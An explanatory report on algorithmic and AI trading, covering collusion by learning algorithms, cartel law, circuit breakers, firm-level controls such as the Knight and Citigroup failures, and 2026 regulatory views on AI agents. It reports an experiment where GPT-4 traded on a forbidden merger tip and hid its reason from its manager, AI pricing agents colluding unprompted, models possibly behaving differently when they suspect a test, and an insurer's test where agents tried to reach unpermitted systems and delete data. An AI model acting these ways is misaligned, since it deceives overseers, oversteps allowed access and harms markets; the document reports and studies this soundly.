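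Market quality usually improves with more competitors. In the quiet market, collusion weakened and prices became more informative as the number of speculators rose from four to nine. In Colliard and colleagues' experiments, spreads narrowed gradually as the number of market makers rose to ten, whereas standard theory predicts that two are enough for full competition. They point out that spreads in Canadian shares also narrowed gradually as high-frequency market makers entered. This is consistent with their account but doesn't prove it, since each new firm may also have brought better technology.

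Collusion can also break down when a speculator adopts a better algorithm. In the noisy market, when both speculators used an α of 0.1, each had a collusion score of 0.8. If only one switched to 0.001, which makes the algorithm forget much more slowly, its score rose to 1.2 and the other's fell to 0.1. If both switched, each scored only 0.2. Dou and colleagues found that programs allowed to choose their own α learned to keep it high, which benefited both. Real firms seem less likely to hold back, since they have spent heavily on speed in a race that also leaves them no better off as a group. An outsider has even more reason to use a better algorithm. In slides on the market-making paper, Liyan Yang (2025) noted that a person who understood the market would always beat the Q-learning programs, which raises the question of why anyone would use them.

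More advanced learning methods do not necessarily solve the problem. Deep learning replaces the table with a neural network, but *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) describes research in which market makers trained this way also set spreads above the competitive level. The paper adds that researchers disagree on whether collusion emerges naturally when such programs interact.

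Goldstein argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that external validity, or whether laboratory results hold in the field, is less of a concern with AI than with people, because algorithms cannot distinguish the laboratory from the field. A Q-learning program indeed cannot, since its table contains no information about whether its counterparties are real. But laboratory results can also mislead because the laboratory market is too simple. Real markets have changing conditions, new entrants and rivals that use different methods, and these may change a program's behavior even if it cannot distinguish the two settings.

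The best field evidence comes from petrol stations. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only after both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from how often and how quickly prices changed, and they don't know which algorithms the stations used. Petrol stations also resemble the quiet market more than a stock exchange does, because each station can see its rival's price at any moment.

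No comparable study exists for financial markets, where, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on who uses which algorithm. It is also unclear how much Q-learning matters in practice. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most experiments on algorithmic collusion use it, although there is no evidence that it is particularly widespread in pricing.

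### Language models as colluders

Language models don't need millions of trials to learn that price wars are costly, because their training data includes writing about them. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products. The agents soon charged more than competitive prices without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their prompts had a large effect on how much more they charged. The objection about training time therefore doesn't apply to language models. However, firms in product markets can see their rivals' prices. Nobody seems to have repeated Dou and colleagues' experiment with language models, which would show whether they can also coordinate when they see only a noisy price.

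Language models have broken trading rules in other ways. In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio under pressure to perform and received a tip about a merger. It often traded on the tip, even though it had been told the company forbade this, and then hid the reason from its manager. GPT-4 is an old model, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current models would do the same.

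Goldstein's argument about external validity does not extend to such agents. Current language models sometimes say they are being tested, and several of the models in the bubble experiments could name the study the researchers were repeating. If a model avoids collusion because it suspects a test, the experiment will understate how often it would collude in live trading.

### What the law looks for

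Cartel law mostly targets agreements. The US Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law also covers "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination. Firms that merely observe and adapt to their rivals generally break neither law. Goldstein says market regulators have likewise relied on evidence of explicit communication or intent, because they thought people could hardly sustain collusion without them.

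*Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) recounts how Christie and Schultz found in 1994 that Nasdaq market makers avoided quotes in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 active shares, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. The pattern alone could not prove an agreement. The US Justice Department later accused 24 firms of enforcing the convention, and its evidence included recorded phone calls in which traders pressured others who had broken it. The firms settled without admitting wrongdoing.

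Two Q-learning programs leave no recordings of an agreement. Their tables contain only numbers, and their owners may never have heard of each other. A speculator that trades too little on its information also breaks no law by that alone, since nobody has a duty to trade more. A regulator would have a stronger case if a firm had seen its program collude in tests and used it anyway, or if rivals had knowingly relied on a common supplier to coordinate them.

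Manipulation law leaves a smaller gap in some jurisdictions. US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order, which is hard to apply to a program that has only learned which orders are profitable. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers trades that are likely to give false signals or hold a price at an artificial level, and regulators don't always have to prove intent. Algorithms that jointly push a price past the asset's value might fall under that rule. But each purchase is a real trade, and news justifies the first part of the rise, so it would be hard to show where ordinary trading ended.

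Language models could make intent easier to investigate, because they generate written reasons for their trades. A note that says "keep the order small so that the others do too" would be much more useful to an investigator than a table of Q-values. But an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and a court would still have to decide whether an agent's intent counts as its owner's.

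## Trading halts and price limits

When buyers disappear or forced sales trigger more forced sales, an exchange can pause trading or refuse trades outside a certain price range. A circuit breaker pauses trading automatically after a price move of a set size. US exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, in response to the crash of October 1987.

### How the main types work

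A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in every share at once. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the US exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA wrote at the SEC's request, sets out the current US rules. A computer compares the S&P 500 with its previous close once a second and sends a halt message if the index has fallen far enough.

A price band applies to a single company's shares. Under the US system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, the band is usually 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes for large companies, and 10% for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can sell them below $95. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the shares' main exchange pauses trading and reopens it with an auction.

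Some futures exchanges also pause trading when the order book is too thin. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a certain level, so one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. CME's Stop Logic pauses trading for a few seconds if a chain of these orders would move the price more than a set amount, which gives new orders time to arrive.

European exchanges mostly use volatility auctions. Each exchange sets its own price ranges and switches a share from continuous trading to an auction if the next trade would fall outside them. Traders can add, change or cancel orders for a few minutes, and the exchange then matches the orders at a single price. No rule halts trading on all of Europe's share markets at once.

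| Rule | Trigger | What stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% before 3:25 pm | All shares and share options | 15 minutes |
| US market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | All shares and share options | Rest of the day |
| US price bands | Quotes stuck at the band for 15 seconds | One share or fund | 5 minutes |
| CME Stop Logic | Stop-loss orders would push the price too far | One futures contract | Seconds |
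| European volatility auction | Next trade outside the exchange's range | Continuous trading in one share | A few minutes |
| Korean circuit breaker | KOSPI share index down 8% | All shares in the index's market | 20 minutes |
| Korean "sidecar" | Index futures up or down 5% for a minute | Program orders in that direction | 5 minutes |

### Why a pause might help, and why traders might rush to beat it

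A pause is most useful when a price has fallen because buyers are missing rather than because the asset is worth less. During the pause, market makers can check their data and post new quotes, long-term investors have time to notice a bargain, and investors who borrowed to buy shares can find more collateral instead of selling. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare some crashes to bank runs, in which people rush to get out because they expect others to.

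The threat of a halt can itself make people hurry. Suppose an investor has to sell today. Selling at once costs x percent in price impact, and getting caught by a halt would cost c percent because the price may be lower when trading resumes. If q is the chance of a halt before the investor could finish selling at a normal pace, it pays to sell at once when:

q × c > x

Suppose selling early costs an investor x = 0.3 and being caught in a halt costs c = 2. The investor should sell early once the probability of a halt, q, is above 15%. Early sales push the price closer to the threshold that triggers a halt, which raises q for everyone else. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory that halts can increase price swings by leading traders to bring their trades forward.

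Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found the same effect in a model without panic. Investors disagree about the future, and optimists borrow to hold more shares than pessimists do. Optimists cannot sell during a halt if bad news arrives, so they sell beforehand to pessimists, who will only pay less. As the price nears the threshold, volatility and trading rise sharply and large falls become more likely. Market data supported these predictions. According to MIT Sloan, share prices in the model were also generally lower with a circuit breaker than without one. Investors as a whole could be better or worse off.

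*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* models a halt whose trigger depends on volatility instead of a fixed price and finds that this weakens the magnet effect.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The US market-wide rule did not halt trading in the Flash Crash. At the time it required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell about 9%, and even a 10% fall could not have stopped trading after 2:30 pm. The futures exchange CME did pause its E-mini contract for five seconds under its own rule, Stop Logic. Duffy (2010), then CME's executive chairman, told the US Senate that just before the pause, sales of 1,100 contracts by several traders lowered the price by 12.75 points, or just over 1%, in about half a second. For less than a millisecond, the spread was 26 times its usual width.

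When trading resumed, more buyers came in and the price began to rise, even though the large seller was still selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the mutual fund company's algorithm, which was selling 75,000 contracts, had sold about 35,000 by 2:45 and continued until 2:51. It therefore sold more than half of the contracts after the pause, as the price rose.

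CME Group overstated the effect of the pause when it credited it with the rally that restored order in the share market that day. The worst falls in individual shares came after the pause, on exchanges it did not cover. This is also a single event, and a price that had fallen so fast might have recovered anyway. Still, the timing is striking, and five seconds could plausibly be enough for buyers to return when most of the missing ones are computer programs.

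### Over a thousand halts on 24 August 2015

After the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced the single-share price bands and lowered the market-wide thresholds to their current levels. The bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the SEC counted 1,278 halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose own shares trade on an exchange.

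Arbitrageurs normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings, but that morning they could not easily trade either the ETFs or the holdings. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the summary of an SEC staff study, reports that E-mini futures had hit their 5% limit and were paused from 9:25 to 9:30. By 9:35, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Exchange-traded products had over 90% fewer shares on offer near the best prices than normal.

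The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three ETFs that track the S&P 500. Two had spreads about six times their usual width. The third, IVV, was halted twice, and between the halts its spread was more than 250 times its usual width. The funds' holdings cannot explain the difference, since they were the same. The halts may have driven market makers away from IVV, but a lack of market makers may also have caused the halts.

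The evidence that halts slowed the recovery is clearer. SEC staff found that NYSE Arca, the main exchange for ETFs, limited how far a fund's price could move when the fund reopened after a halt, according to Financial Advisor. Suppose an ETF has dropped to $70 while its holdings are worth $95. If each reopening can raise the price by at most 5%, the ETF needs seven reopenings to get back to $95, which takes 35 minutes with a five-minute pause before each one.

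Halts were not the only cause. The largest ETF that tracks the Nasdaq-100 traded well below the value of its holdings for several minutes, even though all of those shares had opened on time. In a New York Stock Exchange report, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) found that trading in the first half hour from orders to buy or sell at any price was 6.5 times its July level. Many of these orders seem to have been small investors' stop-loss orders.

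Market makers told Wilson and colleagues that they had held back partly because they feared a market-wide halt. No halt occurred, but only because the index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on their main exchange. It therefore showed a fall of 5.2% when the largest S&P 500 ETF was down 7.8%. The halt rule probably reduced liquidity somewhat without ever pausing trading.

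Exchanges later allowed reopening auctions to run longer and over a wider price range when orders remained unbalanced. In March 2020, exchange-traded products with this arrangement were less likely to be halted again soon after reopening than those without it.

### China's four days in January 2016

China began using a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

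The thresholds for China's circuit breakers were only two percentage points apart, and once the market reached the second, sellers were stuck until the next day. In the formula above, c was large and, after the first halt, q was close to 1. Wang, Kim and colleagues concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the circuit breakers had failed.

The United States had made a similar mistake. On 27 October 1997, its exchanges halted trading when the Dow was down about 4.5%, then closed for the day less than half an hour after reopening, when it was down about 7%. The industry came to believe that the small gap between the thresholds, and the threat of closing for the day, had added to the selling. The Chinese and American cases are probably the best real examples of traders rushing to sell before a halt. But Chinese investors also had other reasons to sell,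 including a falling currency, and share prices there kept dropping later that January without the rule.

### Four US halts in March 2020

The first halts under the current US rules came as COVID-19 spread. The table uses the MWCB Working Group's figures to show how far the S&P 500 fell from the previous day's close.

| Date | 7% halt began | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
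| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically, stopping trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Coordination with futures worked less well. CME had to stop its contracts by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts traded. Since October 2020, the main share-index futures have reopened five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a price to work from.

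The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, since quotes became less volatile soon after each reopening. That evidence is weak. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when volatility is normally highest, so it would probably have fallen later in the morning anyway. In addition, the group consisted of exchanges, with advice from large trading firms, and some of its members were judging their own rules.

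*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a comparison group and reports a more mixed result. Immediately after reopening, volatility rose and wider spreads made trading more expensive, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. Such buying would be expected if the pause gave buyers time to find bargains.

The Working Group also found no magnet effect. It reasoned that 7% had not specially attracted the price, because the index kept falling after each halt. But this doesn't test whether people sold faster as the index approached a 7% fall. On 16 March, for example, the halt came one second after the opening, too soon to study a rush. The index approached 7% gradually during normal trading only on 18 March. Better evidence comes from researchers at the WFE, the exchanges' trade association, who found that traders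 tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The index also fell about 6% on 11 March 2020 and on 4 April 2025 without reaching 7%.

The magnet effect therefore seems to depend on the halt's design. It is more likely when a halt follows a fairly ordinary fall or locks sellers in overnight, and less likely when the halt follows a rare fall and lasts 15 minutes.

### Korea's repeated halts

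South Korea has used its trading halts more than any other large market in recent years. Its main share market used the circuit breaker six times from 2000 to 2025, the last of them on 5 August 2024. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports the tenth halt of 2026, on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened.

The results of trading halts have varied widely. On 4 March 2026, the KOSPI closed down 12.06% despite a halt at 8%, according to Bloomingbit's *A 'promised rebound' within 30 days*. Five days later, it recovered part of its loss after a halt and closed down 5.96%, according to Financial News' *KOSPI holds the 5,200 level despite circuit breaker* (2026). Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026) counted a rise on the next trading day after nine of the first 12 halts. On 7 July, however, the index closed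 down 4.9%, and it lost another 5.4% the next day. Prices often bounce after a very large fall, so the rises don't show that the halts helped.

Brokers partly blame the frequent falls on margin calls and on funds that multiply the daily returns of two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. These funds have to sell after a fall to restore their leverage. A 20-minute halt delays their sales without cancelling them, so it can help only if there are more buyers when trading resumes.

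Korea's sidecar suspends program trading, in which computers send orders for whole baskets of shares, but not individuals' ordinary orders or futures trading. It is meant to stop a fall in futures from spreading to shares. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports that on 28 and 29 July prices kept falling after a sidecar, and a full halt followed. Critics say that orders build up during the five-minute suspension and then flood in. The US had a similar rule from 1988 but dropped it in 1999, after the SEC found that halts could make price discovery worse.

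Im (2026) reports in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* that the main market had 49 sidecars but only nine full halts by late September. Most sidecars therefore did not lead to a full halt, but this is only slight evidence that they work, since some followed sharp rises and many falls of 5% would have stopped short of 8% anyway. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) describes another sidecar on 23 November, the second in two sessions.

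Hong Kong uses a gentler method than a halt. If a large company's share price moves too far from its level five minutes earlier, the shares can trade only within a price band for the next five minutes. This does less harm to traders caught by the restriction because they can still trade, but sellers may find no buyers within the band.

### Markets without a common halt

Nobody can stop the whole currency market, because no regulator has authority over all its banks and trading platforms. A complete halt would disrupt companies' foreign-currency payments as well as investment.

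Currency futures trade on exchanges, and CME pauses them after sharp moves. It did so when sterling crashed in October 2016, while the much larger market between banks stayed open. The BIS report on the crash suggested that the pause may have made things worse, because it removed futures prices that some dealers use to set their own quotes. The CME outage of November 2025 also left dealers without futures prices, though the cause was a technical failure.

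Most crypto exchanges have no circuit breaker, although some reject orders too far from a reference price. Trading never closes, so there is no daily closing price from which to measure a fall, and an exchange that paused alone would lose customers to rivals. An automated market maker keeps trading as long as its blockchain runs. Borrowing also makes a pause riskier, because a fall in prices elsewhere can use up a trader's collateral before the exchange can sell the position. A halt might have slowed the liquidations of October 2025, but only if all the major exchanges had stopped together.

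Share trading is spreading into the night, but the US market-wide rule tracks the S&P 500 only from 9:30 am. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the large market maker Optiver, proposes extending coordinated rules to the hours before the opening. Overnight, E-mini futures have a 7% price limit, with a temporary 3.5% limit within it. The main limit was 5% in March 2020, and futures reached it before three of that month's four market-wide halts. Prices kept moving where trading was still possible. On the morning of 16 March, the largest S&P 500 ETF moved over a range of about 10% before the market opened.

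An overnight halt would also need a different trigger, because many shares hardly trade at night and an index built from their last prices would be as misleading as it was in August 2015. Index futures are the obvious alternative, but a single large order can move them too far when few people are trading. Overnight trading can also stop unexpectedly, as when Blue Ocean, a US platform popular with Korean investors, suspended trading on 5 August 2024 because it could not handle the volume.

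### What AI agents would do with a pause

A general-purpose AI agent could use a short pause better than a person, because it can check prices and news much faster. The five-second pause of 2010 helped programs that only needed to post new quotes. Agents would probably need somewhat longer than five seconds, but far less than the hour that US exchanges chose in 1988.

Automated trading doesn't necessarily justify much shorter halts, because an agent may still have to wait for people. Many financial firms require a person to approve certain actions, and a bank may take hours to move collateral. A 15-minute halt gives a manager time to approve a purchase, while a 30-second halt would bring in only agents whose owners had approved such purchases in advance.

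Agents could also anticipate a halt easily, because the thresholds are public and an agent can estimate q from the latest prices. In Chen and colleagues' model, the rush comes from investors who reason correctly, so better reasoning would not remove it. It is less certain that agents would behave this way. Hansen and Lee's agents began to herd only once their prompts explained when herding would be profitable. But a firm that tuned its agents for profit would probably teach them to sell before a halt. There seems to be no published test of this, though it would be simple to run the same simulated market with and without a threshold and compare how fast the agents sell as the price approaches that level.

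Rules aimed at one type of trader would be hard to apply. Korea's sidecar stops program orders but not individuals' orders, so an agent trading through a private investor's account could probably keep trading. If millions of people used such agents, the sidecar would fail to stop much of the automated selling.

Selling could also move to markets that stay open. Subrahmanyam's theory predicts that when a halt would cover both a main market and a smaller one, some traders move to the smaller one beforehand, which makes its prices more volatile. The incentive should be stronger if the smaller market never stops. An agent with accounts in several places could switch within seconds to a market such as a crypto exchange that offers share futures around the clock. Suppose agents want to sell $1 billion of shares during a halt and send 5% of it to a market where each $10 million sold lowers the price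 by 1%. That $50 million would lower the price there by 5%. Other agents may treat the fall as news about the companies and lower their own bids before the main market reopens, so a halt meant to give buyers time could lower the price at which trading resumes.

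## Controls on firms and their algorithms, and proposals for AI agents

A trading halt stops everyone after prices have moved, but trading firms and their brokers have their own controls, which can catch a bad order before it reaches an exchange. In the United States, the main rule on these controls is the SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let clients do so. Before the rule, some brokers let fast-trading clients send orders under the broker's name without any checks. The EU's MiFID II rules, which have applied since January 2018, are more detailed.

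### The checks an order meets

The table lists the controls in roughly the order in which they apply.

| Control | Main US rules for shares | Main EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Guidance from the brokers' regulator FINRA, but few detailed requirements | Firms test each algorithm, and each substantial change to it, away from the live market |
| Price and size checks | Brokers must block orders with an abnormal price or size, and duplicates | Limits on each order's price, value and volume, and on the number of messages |
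| Position and credit limits | Brokers must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits | Limits based on the firm's capital and its tolerance for risk |
| Kill switch | No general requirement, though exchanges offer them | Firms must be able to cancel all their waiting orders at once |
| Records | A central database tracks each order from start to finish | Orders identify the algorithm responsible, and HFT firms keep order records for five years |
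| Responsible person | The broker's chief executive certifies the controls every year | A person chosen by senior management approves each algorithm before use |

A price check might reject any order more than 5% away from the current price, and a size check might reject any order above $1 million. A program that sends a thousand orders for $5,000 each would pass the size check even though its orders total $5 million, and only a limit on the total would catch it. Firms also distinguish between hard blocks, which reject an order, and soft blocks, which show a warning that the trader can dismiss.

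US futures markets have lighter rules. In 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed requirements for algorithmic traders, including inspection of their source code without a subpoena. Firms objected strongly. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the plan and adopted three broad principles that leave most details to the exchanges.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest market makers in US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty software installation. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm explains what happened:

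1. Knight's order router split each client order into smaller ones. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Two years later, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares had already traded, and never tested whether Power Peg would still stop when an order was complete.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading program that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
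3. When the market opened, the eighth server treated the flag as an instruction to run Power Peg. It kept sending orders because it had no count of the shares already traded.
4. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then ran Power Peg too.

The router turned 212 client orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

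The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a check on the size of each order would have found nothing wrong. Knight lacked an automatic limit on the total size of its positions. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent the orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the orders almost at once.

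It would have helped if a second person had checked the installation, or if someone had read the 97 emails about the error that an internal system sent before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. More thorough testing of the new code might not have helped, since the code worked on the seven servers that had it.

In its first case under the Market Access Rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million, far less than the firm's trading loss. After the loss, Knight needed $400 million from outside investors to survive, and it merged with a rival the following year.

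### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's controls stopped more than half of a mistaken order, but the rest was large enough to move European share prices. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the UK regulators' notices, the trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of their value, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

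Hard blocks rejected $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm that would have sold it in pieces over the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion in the roughly 15 minutes before the trader cancelled the order. Stockholm's main share index briefly fell by about 8%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Citigroup had no hard block that would reject the whole basket for being too large. Its soft block was a pop-up window with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. The team that monitored trading in real time also passed on its alerts too slowly.

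In 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million. Germany's regulator fined the bank's European arm nearly €13 million.

The execution algorithm limited the damage by splitting up the order. It had sold less than 1% of the order when the trader noticed, though that was already 24 times what the trader intended to sell. Splitting an order gives people time to react only if the pace stays slow. In the 2010 Flash Crash, the mutual fund company's algorithm sold faster as trading volume rose.

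Both firms failed under rules already in force. Those rules may still be useful, since blocked orders rarely become public and nobody knows how many disasters such checks have prevented. But the two cases suggest that automatic limits are more dependable than warnings a person has to read.

### Charging fast traders for messages

Regulators and exchanges have also tried to discourage fast trading by making it more expensive. The best evidence comes from the Canadian message fee of April 2012. To recover its costs, Canada's regulator began charging each participant according to how many orders, changes, cancellations and trades it sent. Malinova, Park and Riordan studied the fee's effect on the whole market in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (2013). Its effect on large orders is covered in the section on trading costs.

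A fee on messages falls mostly on market makers:

fee per trade = fee per message × messages per trade

At a fee of 0.02 cents a message, a market maker that sends 50 messages for each trade pays 1 cent per trade, while an investor who sends two pays 0.04 cents. If the market maker updates its quotes less often to save money, more of them go stale and it has to widen its spread.

Malinova and her colleagues found that message traffic fell by 30% and spreads rose by 9% after the fee took effect. Using data on individual participants, they traced the change to those that had sent the most messages, which cut back their activity. Retail investors also earned less on their limit orders. The fee covered every Canadian share from the same day, so there were no unaffected Canadian shares for comparison. But the result fits the New York evidence that cheaper quoting narrows spreads.

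Korajczyk and Murphy found that the same fee made very large orders cheaper. It therefore moved costs from one group of investors to another, and most investors were probably worse off.

The effect of a fee on excess orders depends heavily on its design. In 2012 the Oslo exchange began charging for orders beyond 70 for every trade, but it did not count orders that stayed in the book for at least a second or improved the best price. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard found that traders sent fewer orders per trade, while spreads, depth and volatility did not change. Friederich and Payne found that a similar charge in Milan that year, without such generous exceptions, left order books thinner.

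Transaction taxes are a less targeted control. In August 2012, France introduced a 0.2% tax on purchases of large companies' shares. Colliard and Hoffmann found that trading and liquidity fell, with no sign that the tax had improved the market by driving out harmful traders. France also taxed high-frequency traders' cancelled orders, but few firms had to pay because the tax exempted market making and covered only firms operating in France.

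These charges would do little to restrain a general-purpose AI agent. An agent that reasons for several seconds before each order sends few messages, and one that forecasts a 5% gain will still trade despite a 0.2% tax.

### What regulators said about AI agents in 2026

British officials have discussed trading agents in the most detail. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech given in May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, considered how trading firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. He called for rigorous testing and warned heads of trading that they would be responsible if anything went wrong, according to a Global Trading article of the same title. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic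 AI Risk* (Commons).

By November 2026 Hall sounded more worried, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The evidence is strongest for the loss of liquidity, which has already happened in live markets with conventional programs, and weaker for collusion, which researchers have seen mainly in simulations.

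The most specific idea came in June from the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) suggested exploring limits or kill switches that would restrict or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. By contrast, the kill switch in the table stops one firm, and a circuit breaker responds to a fall in prices instead of faulty models. Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

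Breeden also raised the possibility of including public policy objectives in agents' goals, which Project Logos, the central banks' simulation, could help explore. Ouyang and Sui's bubble experiment gives this idea some support, but in a real market a firm could gain by leaving those objectives out.

Breeden doubted that firms could rely on a person to approve everything agents do. If an agent places 2,000 orders a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them all takes nearly 17 hours. The person will either slow the agent down until it is of little use or start approving orders without reading them, as the Citigroup trader did with the warnings.

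In its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee judged that financial firms still made only limited use of agents in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority and independence. The committee also warned that agents could cause harm even if each did what its owner intended, for instance if many moved deposits or investments at once. It did not say who should pay when an agent's transaction goes wrong. To decide that, a firm would need to know which system started the transaction, whom it represented and what it had permission to do.

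### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally. On 15 October 2026 it published 12 voluntary practices for financial firms that use AI, which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists. Four concern the whole organisation: oversight of strategy by senior leaders, clear responsibilities, AI risk management with proper records, and keeping all of these up to date. The other eight apply to particular uses of AI:

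- assessing the risks before and during use
- choosing a suitable model
- managing data
- understanding how the system reaches its results
- testing and monitoring performance
- human oversight in proportion to the risk
- cyber security
- managing outside suppliers

In one case study, a large life insurer tested AI agents before using them. Testers could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. These results are a good reason to have testers try to make agents misbehave, and to limit which systems agents can reach.

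The practices are much less specific than MiFID II. A consultation version, the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), called them a menu and said they were not meant to set an international standard. A firm could follow all 12 and still let an agent send orders of any size. The practices also mostly address one firm at a time. The last one comes closest to addressing the problem of shared models, because it has firms consider how concentrated their suppliers are. But a firm that changes its supplier to reduce this concentration pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of the market.

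The FSB seems to share Breeden's doubts about human oversight. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* says the limits of what people can review at scale shaped the FSB's advice. A second AI system can read every order, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If an agent makes a serious error in 1% of its orders, a monitor that misses 5% of those errors lets through one bad order in every 2,000. If the monitor uses the same model as the agent and misses half of the errors, it lets through one in every 200.

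### US regulators

US regulators have mainly applied existing rules to AI. Randall (2026) reports in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* that FINRA requires brokers to supervise clients' interactions with AI as strictly as any other contact with clients. That requirement doesn't cover trading, but an AI agent's orders in US shares still have to pass the broker's checks under the Market Access Rule, which makes no exception for AI.

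No US market regulator appears to have proposed a rule specifically for AI trading agents. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, but withdrew it in 2025. That rule concerned how firms steer their clients, so it would have done little about agents that trade in similar ways.

### The case against new rules

Existing rules cover much of what an agent can do wrong. The Market Access Rule applies to an order whether a person, a formula or a language model produced it, and manipulation is illegal in each case. Few regulated firms let agents place trades, so a detailed rule written now would be based mainly on simulations, many of which used old models. In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi acknowledged that AI evolves faster than traditional regulation. A rule that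 described how an agent must reason could be out of date before it took effect.

New rules can also harm markets. The Canadian fee widened spreads, and China's circuit breaker probably encouraged selling. Large firms can bear compliance costs more easily, so heavy rules could leave fewer firms supplying liquidity. Heavy rules could also push trading to crypto exchanges and other places with weaker controls.

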